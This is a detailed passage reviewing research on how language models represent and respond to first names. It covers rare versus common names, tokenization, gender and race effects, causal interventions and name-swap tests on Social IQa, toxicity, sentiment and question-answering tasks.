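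Another weakness of CKA probably does not explain the result. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the uncorrected measure makes random data look similar when each item is represented by many more numbers than there are items. The researchers joined the pieces of a split name end to end, so a three-piece name in BERT has 2,304 numbers instead of 768. This should raise the scores of split names, but their scores were lower (0.088 against 0.149 in layer 9). In GPT-2's layer 7, the averages were 0.001 and 0.004, so the correlation there is based on ranking names by differences close to zero.

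### Different names compared with each other

Jeoung and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Social IQa, then used cosine similarity and CKA to compare its representations of names at each layer. They compared the common names with one another, the rare names with one another, and the two lists with each other. Similarity was low in the first two layers and rose in the middle ones. In the last layer, the rare names were less similar to one another than the common names were. The researchers call this analysis preliminary and present its results only as graphs.

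This seems to contradict the finding that rare names have more similar representations. It doesn't, because Wolfe and Caliskan compared one name with itself in different sentences, while Jeoung and colleagues compared different names. An invented example, in which each representation is an arrow pointing at some angle, shows how both can be true:

| Name | Angle in sentence 1 | Angle in sentence 2 | Cosine with itself in the other sentence | Cosine with the other name of its kind |
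|---|---|---|---|---|
| James | 0° | 40° | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Mary | 10° | 50° | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Andrine | 0° | 10° | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Navajo | 60° | 70° | 0.98 | 0.50 |

James and Mary move a long way between sentences but move together. Andrine and Navajo hardly move, and they stay far apart.

Wolfe and Caliskan call a name less contextualized when its similarity score is high, because the sentence has changed it little, but Jeoung and colleagues use the same phrase for rare names because their similarity is low. Only the first usage fits the ordinary meaning of "contextualized", since two names can differ whether or not a model uses the context.

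The comparison of different names is more relevant to the agreement gap, because the agreement score also compares different names in the same question. If a model represents Andrine and Navajo very differently, its answers about them may differ more often. Jeoung and colleagues say their finding partly explains GPT-2's lower agreement for rare names.

A result from GPT-2's last layer warrants caution. In the pretrained model, any two words have on average an almost perfect cosine similarity there, according to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), so cosines in that layer may reflect little of what words mean. More importantly, the model processes later words using a name's representations in the layers below, not its final one. If the added output layer reads only a marker token, as in the set-up that Sap and colleagues used, the name's last-layer representation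 cannot influence the answer. Differences in the last layer could still be a sign of differences in earlier layers that do influence it.

### Groups of neurons

Jeoung and colleagues also examined the neurons in GPT-2's feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. They recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each token and stacked the results from all layers into one table. They applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the table as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern is a group of neurons that tend to respond together.

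The researchers show results for eight names. Mary, Elizabeth, James and Robert activated different groups from Andrine, Leuven, Navajo and Windfield. The tokenizer also split all four rare names into pieces, so the difference could come from rarity, from tokenization or from the ordinary words inside the names. A group that responds to "field" in Windfield may respond just as strongly to the same word in "a field of wheat". The researchers say that this analysis does not explain why the predictions diverge.

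### Changing values inside the model

A model may represent two names differently without this affecting its output. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the internal values and checking whether the output changes. Vig and colleagues did this for gender, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators. In their study, a neuron is one of the numbers in a layer's representation of a word. An attention head is a part of a layer that controls how much each word draws on the others.

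They changed "nurse" to "man" in "The nurse said that", ran the model on the new sentence, and saved the value of a chosen neuron. Then they ran the model on the original sentence with that neuron set to the saved value. Any change in the odds of "he" against "she" is the natural indirect effect through the neuron. To measure the natural direct effect, they ran the model on the "man" sentence with the neuron held at its value from the "nurse" sentence.

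The neuron experiments used 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing the most influential 4 percent of neurons had as large an effect as changing all of them, and more than half of those neurons were in the embedding layer and the first layer after it. Changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3, while their separate effects added up to 4.0, so the neurons worked in combination. An untrained copy of the model had a total effect of 0.12, so the gender effect came from training.

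To study attention heads, the researchers used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and changed the pronoun. Ten of the model's 144 heads were enough to match the effect of all 144, and the first six they selected were in layers 4 and 5. The other models that predict text from left to right gave similar results. In BERT, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one way of scoring the possible endings but not under another.

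These experiments show that particular components carry a gender effect to the output, which a correlation cannot establish, but they tested professions and pronouns rather than names. The researchers used only professions that GPT-2 keeps as single tokens, so the same procedure would have excluded the name Andrine. The contrast between an occupation and "man" or "woman" remains a standard test for methods that trace a model's internal workings, for example in *Beyond Patching* (2026).

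*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes work by Mathwin and colleagues that traced how GPT-2 uses the gender of a name to predict a pronoun. After "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", the model should predict "he". An automated search for the connections that matter for this prediction found a path through four attention heads. Two, in layers 4 and 6, bring information from the name to the word "is", and two more, in layers 9 and 10, use it to produce the pronoun. A name's gender can therefore reach the output through identifiable parts of GPT-2, at least when the task is to predict a pronoun.

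Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, tested whether changing a model's internal representations of names affects its judgements about people. They took 200 pairs of names, each with one name kept as a single token and one split into several, and shifted the two names' representations in opposite directions, for example one toward competence and the other away from it. They then reversed the shift and compared the model's later choices between two options. The choice moved in the expected direction for all 200 pairs in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and for 195 in Ministral-3-3B. What a model encodes at a name can evidently influence a later decision. But the researchers chose the direction and size of the shift, so the experiment does not show that the natural difference between two names is large enough to have the same effect.

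The natural differences between whole and split names did not reliably persist to the output. In the middle layers, words of praise were more probable after whole names than after split ones when the model was assessing someone for a fellowship or a job. Close to the output, this gap shrank for fellowships and reversed for jobs. A gap in the middle layers therefore does not reliably predict even the direction of the gap in a model's answers.

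### Testing the link to divergent answers

None of these studies shows that low frequency in training text causes the divergent answers on Social IQa. Wolfe and Caliskan measured name frequency and representations but did not measure models' answers to questions. Jeoung and colleagues measured answers and representations but did not intervene on the representations or count names in the training text.

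The method of Vig and colleagues could test part of the explanation. A researcher could give the fine-tuned GPT-2 the checkup question with Andrine, replace its internal values at the name with those for James, and see whether the answer changes to the one James gets. Repeating this for all 200 rare names would show whether the agreement gap closes, and doing it layer by layer would show where the gap arises. Split names make the replacement harder, because James has one position in the text and Andrine has at least two.

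Even a successful exchange would not show why the model represents the names differently. To test the effect of frequency itself, researchers have to change how often a word appears in the training text. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) does this to study how frequency affects what a model learns about comparing two things, such as which of two countries is larger. In the training text of one open model, larger countries tend to appear more often (a correlation of 0.62), so a model could do fairly well by choosing the country mentioned more often. For names, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on text with many mentions of Andrine and the other on text with few, and compare their answers about her.

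## Experiments that separate frequency, gender and tokenization

Replacing James with Andrine changes the name's frequency, gender and number of tokens at once. Longer lists of names do not average out these differences, because a name's rarity in training text correlates with its gender, race and tokenization, as Wolfe and Caliskan found.

Researchers can separate the effects of frequency, gender and tokenization by matching, which means comparing groups of names that differ in only one of these properties. They can also use regression, which estimates the contributions of several properties at once. Both methods account only for measured properties, and both need names that break the usual pattern, such as women's names that a tokenizer keeps as a single token.

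An and Rudinger started with 5,748 first names from American voter files and wanted 30 for every combination of race, gender and number of tokens. With the RoBERTa and GPT-2 tokenizers, they found only 12 single-token names of Black women and 8 of Hispanic women.

### Success rates of wrong answers

Their experiment relies on an earlier method that measures which wrong answers a model chooses for which names. In *SODAPOP*, An, Li and colleagues (2022) took 50 situations from Social IQa and asked of each, "How would you describe [NAME]?" They used RoBERTa to generate many wrong answers, called distractors, by replacing up to three tokens in each correct answer. A fine-tuned BERT then chose between the correct answer and two distractors. With 220 names, this produced 19.2 million questions.

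The success rate of a word w for a name n is

SR(w, n) = (distractors containing w that the model chose for n) / (all distractors containing w that it saw for n)

An and Rudinger gave BERT 5,457 distractors containing "violent" in questions about Nichelle. The model chose 183 of them over the correct answer, a success rate of 3.35 percent (the paper prints 3.28). A name's success-rate vector lists the success rates of all the words for that name. If a model ignored names, every name would have nearly the same vector.

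In the SODAPOP experiment, each vector covered 443 words. BERT chose distractors containing "violent" about 4 percent more often, in relative terms, for Black women's names than for White women's names. If the average success rate were about the same as Nichelle's, this would amount to roughly one extra wrong choice per thousand distractors. The largest relative difference for any word in this comparison was 6 percent, for "innocent".

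An and colleagues checked these differences with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the names between the two groups and counts how often the shuffled groups differ more than the original ones. The p-value for "violent" was 0.00001, which remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 443 words. The p-values for "dead" (0.0054), which was also associated with Black women's names, and "outgoing" (0.0018), which was associated with White women's names, did not. Because the test shuffles names, it provides some evidence that the result would hold for other names of the same kind, unlike the t-tests used by Jeoung and colleagues.

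The researchers also sorted the vectors into two clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups similar items without using labels. The clusters matched gender for 98 percent of White names, 70 percent of Hispanic names, 58 percent of Black names and 52 percent of Asian names. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

BERT may distinguish less between men and women when their names are Black or Asian. Another possible explanation is that K-means finds the largest division, which among Black names could be between names kept as one token and names split into several. This explanation fits a further result. After the researchers applied a method meant to remove information about race from BERT, the match between clusters and gender rose from 58 to 86 percent for Black names and stayed at 98 percent for White names, possibly because removing one source of variation made gender easier to find.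 SODAPOP did not control for the number of tokens, so its results cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Names grouped by race, gender and token count

An and Rudinger repeated the measurement with names sorted into 24 groups, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic categories, two genders and one, two or three tokens. Using BERT's tokenizer, they selected 686 names. Most groups had the full 30, but the group of three-token Asian men's names had only 7. They used 608 names for RoBERTa and GPT-2. They built about 4.8 million questions. Each name's vector had 736 entries for BERT and 660 for the other two models.

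To test whether a model treats two groups differently, they tried to tell from a name's vector which group it belongs to:

1. Pick three names at random from each group and average their vectors.
2. Assign every name in both groups to the nearer average.
3. Calculate x, the share of names assigned to the correct group.
4. Shuffle all the names into two new groups of the same sizes, repeat the procedure, and call the result x′.

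The p-value is the share of 10,000 shuffles in which x′ is greater than x. An and Rudinger give 0.5 as the value of x for a fair model, but it would be slightly higher because the six names that define the averages lie close to them. With two groups of 30, those six would nearly always be classified correctly, as would half of the other 54, which gives about 0.55. The same effect raises x′ for the shuffled groups, so it does not distort the p-values.

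For BERT, x was close to 1 for almost all pairs of groups, with p below 0.001. The 24 groups make 276 pairs, and chance would produce a p-value that low in fewer than one of them on average. The test perfectly separated single-token names of Black women from those of White women, so the number of tokens cannot explain that difference. It also separated single-token names of White men and White women more than 80 percent of the time. When the researchers held race and gender fixed and varied the number of tokens, BERT again treated the groups differently.

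The exception was that the test could not distinguish single-token names of Asian men from those of Asian women. This may be because BERT associates these names only weakly with a gender, as can happen with Chinese names in the Latin alphabet. The result agrees with the 52 percent in SODAPOP but hardly confirms it independently. Both papers describe a BERT fine-tuned with the same settings to the same accuracy (60.51 percent), so they probably tested the same model.

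RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed the same tendency, but less strongly. An and Rudinger suggest that differences in tokenizers, training text and pretraining methods might explain this. Group size may also matter, since it is harder to get a low p-value from 8 names than from 30.

The researchers did not match the groups on frequency. They counted how often 608 of the names appeared in Wikipedia and a collection of books, and found that single-token names were usually more frequent than split ones. A difference between one-token and two-token names could therefore be an effect of frequency. Names with two and three tokens had similar frequencies, so comparing those is a better test of tokenization. The comparisons of race and gender have a similar weakness, because even among single-token names, those of White men may appear more often in the training text than those of Black women. When the researchers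 coloured a map of BERT's vectors by frequency, they saw only weak clustering.

### Separable groups with equal accuracy

Jeoung and colleagues found no significant gender difference in average accuracy, which can be consistent with the separation of men's and women's names. A test of whether two groups can be told apart combines evidence from hundreds of words, so many small differences can add up to a clear separation.

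Suppose that for every word, the average success rates for men's and women's names differ by half a standard deviation (half the typical spread among names of one gender). Someone who knew only a name's success rate for "violent" could guess its gender correctly about 60 percent of the time. If all 736 words varied independently, the nearest-average procedure would be right about 99.9 percent of the time. Real success rates are not independent, because many of the words appear in the same distractors, so separating the groups takes larger differences or more words. Still, a value of x near 1 shows that a model treats two groups in consistently different ways, though it indicates little about how large the differences are.

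The two results don't contradict each other. Average accuracy doesn't show most of this pattern, because different errors about men and women can add up to the same error rate.

Neither measures harm. The test would separate two groups equally well whether the model associated them with "tall" and "early" or with "violent" and "quiet". Judging whether the differences matter requires looking at the words and their success rates. In SODAPOP, some of the words are offensive, but the effects are small.

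The SODAPOP experiment improves on the comparison of men's and women's names by Jeoung and colleagues in one respect. It changes only the name in each situation, so a difference between the results for men's and women's names is a direct effect of the name.

### Which names get a token of their own

Nayeem and Rafiei studied tokenization on a much larger scale in their NameTrace project, published in September 2026. They point out that researchers often treat names like Emily and Emilee as equivalent, although a tokenizer may keep Emily whole and split Emilee into "Emi" and "lee".

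They ran 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida's voter register, through the tokenizers of 12 current models. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all of them. DeepSeek's tokenizer encoded 4,998 names as single tokens, and the Aya model's encoded 20,020. Some of the models share a tokenizer, so the 12 models produced eight different tokenization patterns.

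Among 7,469 fairly common names with a clear association, 49.8 percent of men's names stayed whole in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7 percent of women's. When names were grouped by both race and gender, the share ranged from 12.1 percent for Black women's names to 64.8 percent for White men's.

They then used regression to adjust for the number of voters with each name and the number of letters in it. The result is an odds ratio, where the odds are the share of names that are a single token divided by the share that are split into several. The unadjusted ratios below are calculated from the published percentages.

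| Comparison | Odds ratio before adjustment | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Men's names against women's | 2.9 | 3.36 |
| Black names against White | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Asian names against White | 0.97 | 1.55 |

The adjustment explains part of the gap between Black and White names but widens the gap between men's and women's names. This is probably because it uses voter counts rather than frequency in text. Men's names are more common in text, so a man's name can appear there much more often than a woman's name with equally many voters. Similarly, an Asian name that is rare in Florida can be common in text. The adjusted odds ratios are good evidence that tokenizers favour men's names, but they do not show that this holds among names that are equally frequent in text.

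### Two hundred matched pairs

To find out whether a single token makes a difference inside a model, Nayeem and Rafiei built 200 pairs of names. One name in each pair was a single token for Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B, and the other had two or three tokens in all three models. Both names in a pair had the same gender and racial or ethnic association. The researchers chose the pairs with the lowest value of

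|Δ log count| + 0.25 |Δ length| + 1.5 |Δ race share| + 1.5 |Δ gender share| + 0.25 (if the first letters differ)

Here Δ is the difference between the two names, the count is the number of voters with a given name, and the shares are the proportions of those voters who belong to the name's main racial group and gender. Because the formula adds the differences, a close match on one property can make up for a poorer match on another.

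The models read a short description of a candidate, ending with a phrase such as "In one adjective, Emily seems". The four tasks concerned a fellowship, a job, a patient and a loan. The researchers took the model's internal values at a middle layer, converted them into probabilities for a list of adjectives, and calculated a score:

S = Σₐ P(a) wₐ

P(a) is the probability of adjective a and wₐ is its weight for the task. For the fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. For the patient, the score measures concern, so "worried" has a weight of 4.06 and "healthy" −2.88.

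They used half the pairs to choose the adjectives and the layer, and the other half to measure the gap in score between whole and split names. A positive gap means the whole name scored higher.

| Scale | Qwen, middle layer | Llama, middle layer | Ministral, middle layer | Average, middle layer | Average, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship (promise) | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.131 | −0.027 |
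| Job (competence) | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Patient (concern) | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Loan (trustworthiness) | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

An average gap of 0.131 has the same effect as moving about 1.6 percentage points of probability from "lacking" to "excellent". All four averages at the middle layer are significantly above zero, but Qwen accounts for more than 90% of each, and the gaps in Llama and Ministral are tiny.

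The average gaps were positive for both men's and women's names, but they differed in size. For the fellowship, the gap was 0.198 among women's names and 0.065 among men's, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The effects of gender and tokenization are therefore not additive, at least in these models. Black names had the largest gaps on all four scales.

### Gaps that disappear or reverse

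At the output, the fellowship gap was no longer distinguishable from zero, the job and patient gaps had reversed, and only the loan gap was still positive. The contrast with the middle layers was clearer when Nayeem and Rafiei extended the test to eight models. Of the 32 combinations of model and task, 23 had a positive gap in the middle layers, while 22 had a negative gap at the output. The job gap was negative at the output in seven of the eight models.

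The middle-layer gaps also depend heavily on which layer the researchers measure. They read Qwen at layer 18 for the three-model comparison and at layer 30 for the eight-model comparison, with a slightly different list of adjectives. Between the two, the patient gap rose from 0.170 to 0.984 and the loan gap fell from 0.154 to −0.070. The researchers chose each layer partly because the signal was strong there, so the gaps don't represent the model as a whole.

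Further training can also change the gaps. The patient gap was 1.539 in the pretrained version of Qwen3-4B and −0.056 in a version with additional training. Both versions use the same tokenizer, so how the tokenizer splits a name does not by itself determine how a model describes the person.

The gaps appear to be systematic. When the researchers subtracted the average gap in the first half of the pairs from the gap in the second half, 73 to 97 percent of the second half's gap disappeared, depending on the task. The averages therefore do not come from a few odd names, but the gap for any particular pair may still be unpredictable.

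The edits that pushed two names' internal representations in opposite directions used a separately built set of 200 pairs. The model had to award a single place to one of two candidates with identical records. The difference in choice probability between each edit and its reverse was 0.153 in Qwen, 0.155 in Llama and 0.094 in Ministral.

Three control edits tested whether any change of the same size would have the same effect. One used the direction for an unrelated quality, another mixed up favourable and unfavourable adjectives, and the third used random directions. In Qwen and Llama, the intended edit had a larger effect than all three controls. In Ministral, this was clear only at a slightly earlier layer.

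Nayeem and Rafiei state that they could not observe how often each name appeared in the models' training text, and they do not claim to have isolated the effect of tokenization. Their design makes tokenization hard to separate from frequency, because names that three tokenizers keep whole are probably more frequent in text than names that all three split, even when equal numbers of voters have them.

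### Comparing words on either side of the cut-off

The way a tokenizer is built offers a way around this problem. Byte-pair encoding adds strings to the vocabulary one at a time, roughly from most to least frequent, until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. Strings just above and just below that cutoff therefore have almost the same frequency, but only those above it get their own token.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, used this to estimate the effect of having a token. If k is a string's position in the order, K the cut-off and Y the average log probability that the model gives to the string where it occurs, the effect is the jump in Y at the cut-off:

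ψ = lim(k→K⁻) E[Y | k] − lim(k→K⁺) E[Y | k]

A regression discontinuity design compares strings just on either side of the cut-off, those with a token and those without. In a model with 57 million parameters, the jump at the cut-off was 2.88, so having a token made a string about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the factor was about 2.7.

Tokenization can therefore have a large effect on how well a model predicts strings of equal frequency. But the strings tested were of all kinds, not just names, and a model that assigns a lower probability to "Emilee" need not treat a person with that name differently. Lesci and colleagues also had to train their own models, because developers seldom publish which strings would have been added to the vocabulary next. None of the studies described here applies the method to names and judgements about people.

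### Regression with popularity and token count

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) used regression to compare frequency with gender more directly. They gave five small models sentences such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025" and asked which of two names fitted better. The comparison covers only fairly common names, all among the 500 most popular for boys or girls in the 1980s or the 2010s.

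The models were more likely to choose women's names and more popular names. The odds of choosing a name were lower by a factor of 1.28 to 2.20 if it was a man's. In four of the five models, the gender estimate was larger than the popularity estimate. This comparison is loose, because gender is a yes-or-no property and the size of the popularity estimate depends on the units used to measure popularity.

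Bhetwal and colleagues left the number of tokens out of their regression because it was about the same for names that the models chose often and rarely. But a list of popular names probably contains few that a tokenizer splits into many pieces. The popularity figures come from birth records, and the researchers call their analysis observational. The order of the two names mattered far more than anything about the names themselves. Depending on the model, the first name had 2.5 to 22 times the odds of being chosen that the second had.

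Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, tested a search model, ColBERTv2, which is built on BERT. The model scores how well a document fits a query by finding the best match in the document for each token of the query and adding up the matches:

S(Q, D) = Σᵢ maxⱼ qᵢ · dⱼ

The vectors qᵢ and dⱼ represent the tokens of the query and the document. Because the score is a sum, Kong could divide any change in it exactly among the query's tokens. For the query "Who is an experienced doctor?", a profile scored 2.72 with the name Jasmine and 2.47 with Neha.

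The main experiment, published in November 2026, combined 120 pairs of names with 33 professions and 14 profiles, for 55,440 swaps. Swapping a man's name for a woman's changed the score 1.21 times as much as swapping two names of the same gender. Differences in frequency and number of tokens had no significant effect. Some pairs were matched on frequency, but Kong's regressions pool them with the rest and so provide no separate estimate for the matched pairs.

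The null result for frequency is also less firm than it sounds. All the pairs came from only 60 names, and the tokenizer splits 44 of them. An earlier version of the analysis mistakenly left out part of the model, and in that version the frequency term was significant (p = 0.027) and mislabeled. The term was no longer significant after Kong corrected the scoring.

### Invented names

Invented words almost never appear in training text, so they can show how much of a name's effect depends on familiarity. Kong replaced Emily with strings like Zephyrox and Quorveline and compared the effect with swaps between real names, such as Emily and Lakisha. The invented strings changed the score by 13.7 percent on average and the real names by 11.4 percent. Changing "ten years" to another number of years changed it by only 1.5 percent.

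Kong also looked at where in the query the changes occurred. Changes at small words like "who" and "is" were on average 1.39 times as large as changes at words like "doctor" when one name replaced another, and 1.59 times as large when an invented string replaced a name. Since meaningless strings produce the same pattern, the first ratio is not by itself evidence of social bias. With only five swaps of each kind, the two ratios are not reliably different. The comparison also does not rule out effects of race and gender in the ordinary swaps, because replacing Emily with Zephyrox makes it unclear whether the profile is about a person.

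Invented names can still suggest a gender. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) describes a test in which ChatGPT and another chatbot, Vicuna, completed sentences such as "Although Pelcra was sick..." English women's names end in vowels more often than men's. ChatGPT used a feminine pronoun for 71 percent of invented names ending in a vowel and 25 percent of those ending in a consonant. For Vicuna, the figures were 40 and 2 percent.

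This test comes closest to separating gender from frequency, because Pelcra and Pelcrad are equally unknown and differ by one letter. It also bears on the rarest names in American birth records, such as Leuvenia. A model may treat Leuvenia as a woman's name because of its ending, even if the name hardly ever appeared in the training data. However, the test measured only pronoun choice, and the extra letter could also change how a tokenizer splits the name.

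### Whether any design isolates frequency

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a name's frequency in training text. An and Rudinger varied race, gender and the number of tokens but did not control for frequency. Nayeem and Rafiei matched on the number of voters rather than on frequency in training text. The two regressions include some measure of popularity or frequency, but one covers only popular names and the other only 60 names. The cut-off design holds frequency nearly constant to measure the effect of tokenization, whereas isolating the effect of frequency would require varying it while holding tokenization constant.

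The evidence is better for gender and tokenization than for frequency. Gender affects how BERT treats names with the same number of tokens, and it affects which pronouns ChatGPT uses even for invented names. Tokenization affects how well a model predicts strings of the same frequency, but outside BERT its effect on judgements about people is small or inconsistent.

A test of frequency would keep the number of tokens fixed. By Wolfe and Caliskan's figures, BERT's tokenizer keeps about 750 White men's names as single tokens. Researchers could divide these names into several groups by their frequency in Wikipedia, with similar lengths and ages in each group, and compare agreement on Social IQa across the groups. If agreement still fell as the names became rarer, gender, race and tokenization could not explain the drop.

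That test would not work for the names on Jeoung and colleagues' LEAST list, because a tokenizer almost never gives a name like Andrine its own token. Researchers would have to add such names to the vocabulary and train a model from scratch, as Lesci and colleagues did with their small models. Until someone does, the lower agreement across rare names could be due to their rarity, their being split into several tokens, or both.

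## Name replacement tests on other tasks

Replacing names changes model outputs on many tasks besides Social IQa. Average accuracy usually changes little, as in the comparison of common and rare names after fine-tuning, but individual outputs change more often. Accuracy falls sharply mainly when a model has learned to answer using information from training about a famous person instead of the text.

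### Sentiment and toxicity scores

In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) tested a toxicity model and a sentiment model on 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, including Reddit. They replaced a pronoun such as "he" or "she" in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. In the paper's examples, the toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, although both sentences express the same attitude. The sentiment model, whose scale runs from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), scored them at −0.30 and −0.60, so it rated the sentence with the lower toxicity score as more negative.

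They defined four measures. Here f(x) is the model's score for the original comment x, and f(xₙ) is its score after name n replaces the pronoun.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Score sensitivity of one name | average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all comments |
| Score deviation | standard deviation of f(xₙ) across names, averaged over comments |
| Score range | highest f(xₙ) minus lowest f(xₙ), averaged over comments |
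| Label distance | 1 − (comments labelled toxic both with the pronoun and with the name) / (comments labelled toxic with either), averaged over names |

The score range was 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment, depending on the source of the comments. The score deviation was about 0.02 for toxicity and 0.07 to 0.08 for sentiment. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that the sentiment model is much more sensitive to names, but its scale is twice as long, and as a share of the scale its range is a little under twice that of the toxicity model. Ranges from different studies are hard to compare because a longer list of names will usually include some with more extreme scores.

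A single name had a small effect on the toxicity score when averaged over many comments. On Reddit comments, some names raised the score by just over 0.03 and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Names changed the score more in mild comments than in clearly toxic ones (the correlation between the size of the change and the original score was −0.48).

The label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the score required to count as toxic. The researchers take this to mean that roughly 10 to 40 percent of toxic comments could lose their label, which is probably too high because the distance also counts comments that gain the label. If a model labels 100 comments toxic with the pronoun and 100 with a name, and 90 comments are in both groups, the distance is 1 − 90/110 = 0.18, but only 10 percent of the original group lost the label. If gains and losses balance like this, distances of 0.10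 to 0.40 correspond to losses of about 5 to 25 percent.

The invariance assumption is also weaker here than in Social IQa. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores. They chose controversial people because models were likely to have strong associations with them, so the results are little evidence of how either model would treat an ordinary person named James or Andrine.

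### Swapping two people in a question

Shwartz and colleagues tested first names without surnames. They wrote 26 question templates with slots for two people of the same gender, filled them with common names and the first names of people in the news, and then swapped the two names. The model's answer should be the person in the same role before and after the swap. If the answer changes to the person in the other role, it has flipped.

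Each model had learned one of two tasks. In SQuAD, a model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. In Winogrande, it decides which of two people or things belongs in a blank. Some models had first been trained on RACE, a collection of reading exams.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Correct answers on the templates | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | SQuAD | 49.6% | 15.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | SQuAD | 82.2% | 9.8% |
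| RoBERTa-large | RACE, then SQuAD | 87.9% | 7.7% |
| XLNet-base | SQuAD | 54.5% | 7.3% |
| XLNet-large | SQuAD | 82.9% | 14.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | Winogrande | 90.5% | 2.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | RACE, then Winogrande | 96.1% | 0.2% |

The fairest comparison between the tasks uses the same model, RoBERTa-large, whose answers flipped 9.8 percent of the time after training on SQuAD and 2.5 percent after training on Winogrande. The researchers suggest that Winogrande's many examples with interchangeable names taught the model to ignore who the names might refer to. They did not test this explanation, and the two tasks differ in other ways.

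XLNet-base flipped less often than XLNet-large but was right only about half the time. Most flips came from a few templates. In RoBERTa-base, the five most affected templates had an average flip rate of 51 percent. Assuming every template received the same number of name pairs, those five accounted for more than 60 percent of all flips.

### When a name belongs to one famous person

Several of the most fragile names belonged to people in the news. With RoBERTa-large trained on SQuAD, questions with the name Hillary flipped 34.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent overall. In RoBERTa-base, the most fragile name was Meghan, at 36.8 percent. Fame does not explain every case, since Emily was the second most fragile name in RoBERTa-large and the most fragile in XLNet-large.

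A name's frequency in text matters less here than how many of its mentions refer to the same person. The news data that Shwartz and colleagues used contained 373,952 mentions of Hillary Clinton and 322,466 of Robert Mueller, who led an investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 American election. The largest GPT-2 predicted "Clinton" with a probability of 80.9 percent when the prompt was only "Hillary". When the prompt was only "Robert", its most likely next word had a probability of 2.1 percent and did not lead to Mueller. Robert was the third most common name in the 1990 American census data and Hillary was 788th, so ordinary text contains many other Roberts and few other Hillarys.

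Context weakened the association between "Hillary" and "Clinton", but after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Hillary", the model still gave "Clinton" a probability of 46.5 percent.

These associations can also affect the tone of what a model writes. Shwartz and colleagues had GPT-2 continue sentences such as "Donald is a" and used a sentiment model to score how negative the continuations were. In the largest GPT-2, the average score was 0.546 for Donald and 0.331 across all names. Alice had the most negative continuations, at 0.620, although the researchers' lists of famous people contain no Alice.

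A model may treat a name that appears often in the news as a reference to one public figure, and it may have learned too little about a name that hardly appears. Shwartz and colleagues tested only the first possibility, but they called the treatment of very uncommon names an equally important question.

This complicates the comparison of the 200 most common American names with the 200 rarest. If the common list includes names like Donald that models associate with one person, those names could lower the list's agreement score and make the effect of rarity look smaller than it is. Names of medium frequency might get the most consistent answers, but comparing only the two extremes can't show this.

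### The best and worst names for BERT

In *What's in a Name?* (2020), Balasubramanian, Jain and colleagues tried 50 random name replacements for each text and kept the ones that gave BERT its lowest and highest scores. They also measured stability, the share of texts for which no replacement changed the model's prediction.

The table gives F-scores, which combine the share of a model's predictions that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds. A perfect score is 100.

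| Task | Names replaced | Original | Random names | Worst names | Best names | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether two sentences mean the same | Companies | 84.8 | 85.5 | 79.9 | 90.0 | 86.8% |
| Correcting grammar | People | 50.9 | 50.0 | 36.5 | 58.3 | 75% |
| Finding all mentions of a person | People | 76.5 | 76.4 | 60.9 | 87.9 | 12.9% |

Random names changed the average score by less than one point on every task, while the worst names lowered it by 5 to 16 points. In one case, BERT corrected "it go to tell it to his queen" to "went to tell" when the sentence was about Penny, but to "go tell" when it was about Bujalski. Similarly, accuracy on Social IQa hardly differed between the lists, even though the answers did.

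The stability of 12.9 percent makes the third task look extremely fragile, partly because a text counts as unstable if even one of 50 name replacements changes the prediction. If each replacement independently had a 4 percent chance of changing the prediction, about 13 percent of texts (0.96⁵⁰) would keep the same prediction through all 50. The real rate for a single replacement could be much higher, since some texts are probably more fragile than others, but it can't be determined from the stability score. The texts in this task are also long documents, so a new name could affect many of the model's decisions.

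### Looking for a cause in frequency and tokens

Balasubramanian and colleagues used company names in the sentence-comparison task to check whether BERT did worse on names that were rare in the fine-tuning data. They found no strong correlation. BERT did better with Facebook, which appeared in no fine-tuning examples, and Goldman, which appeared in four, than with Microsoft, which appeared in more than 30. This is weak evidence about rare first names, because all three companies surely appeared many times in BERT's pretraining data.

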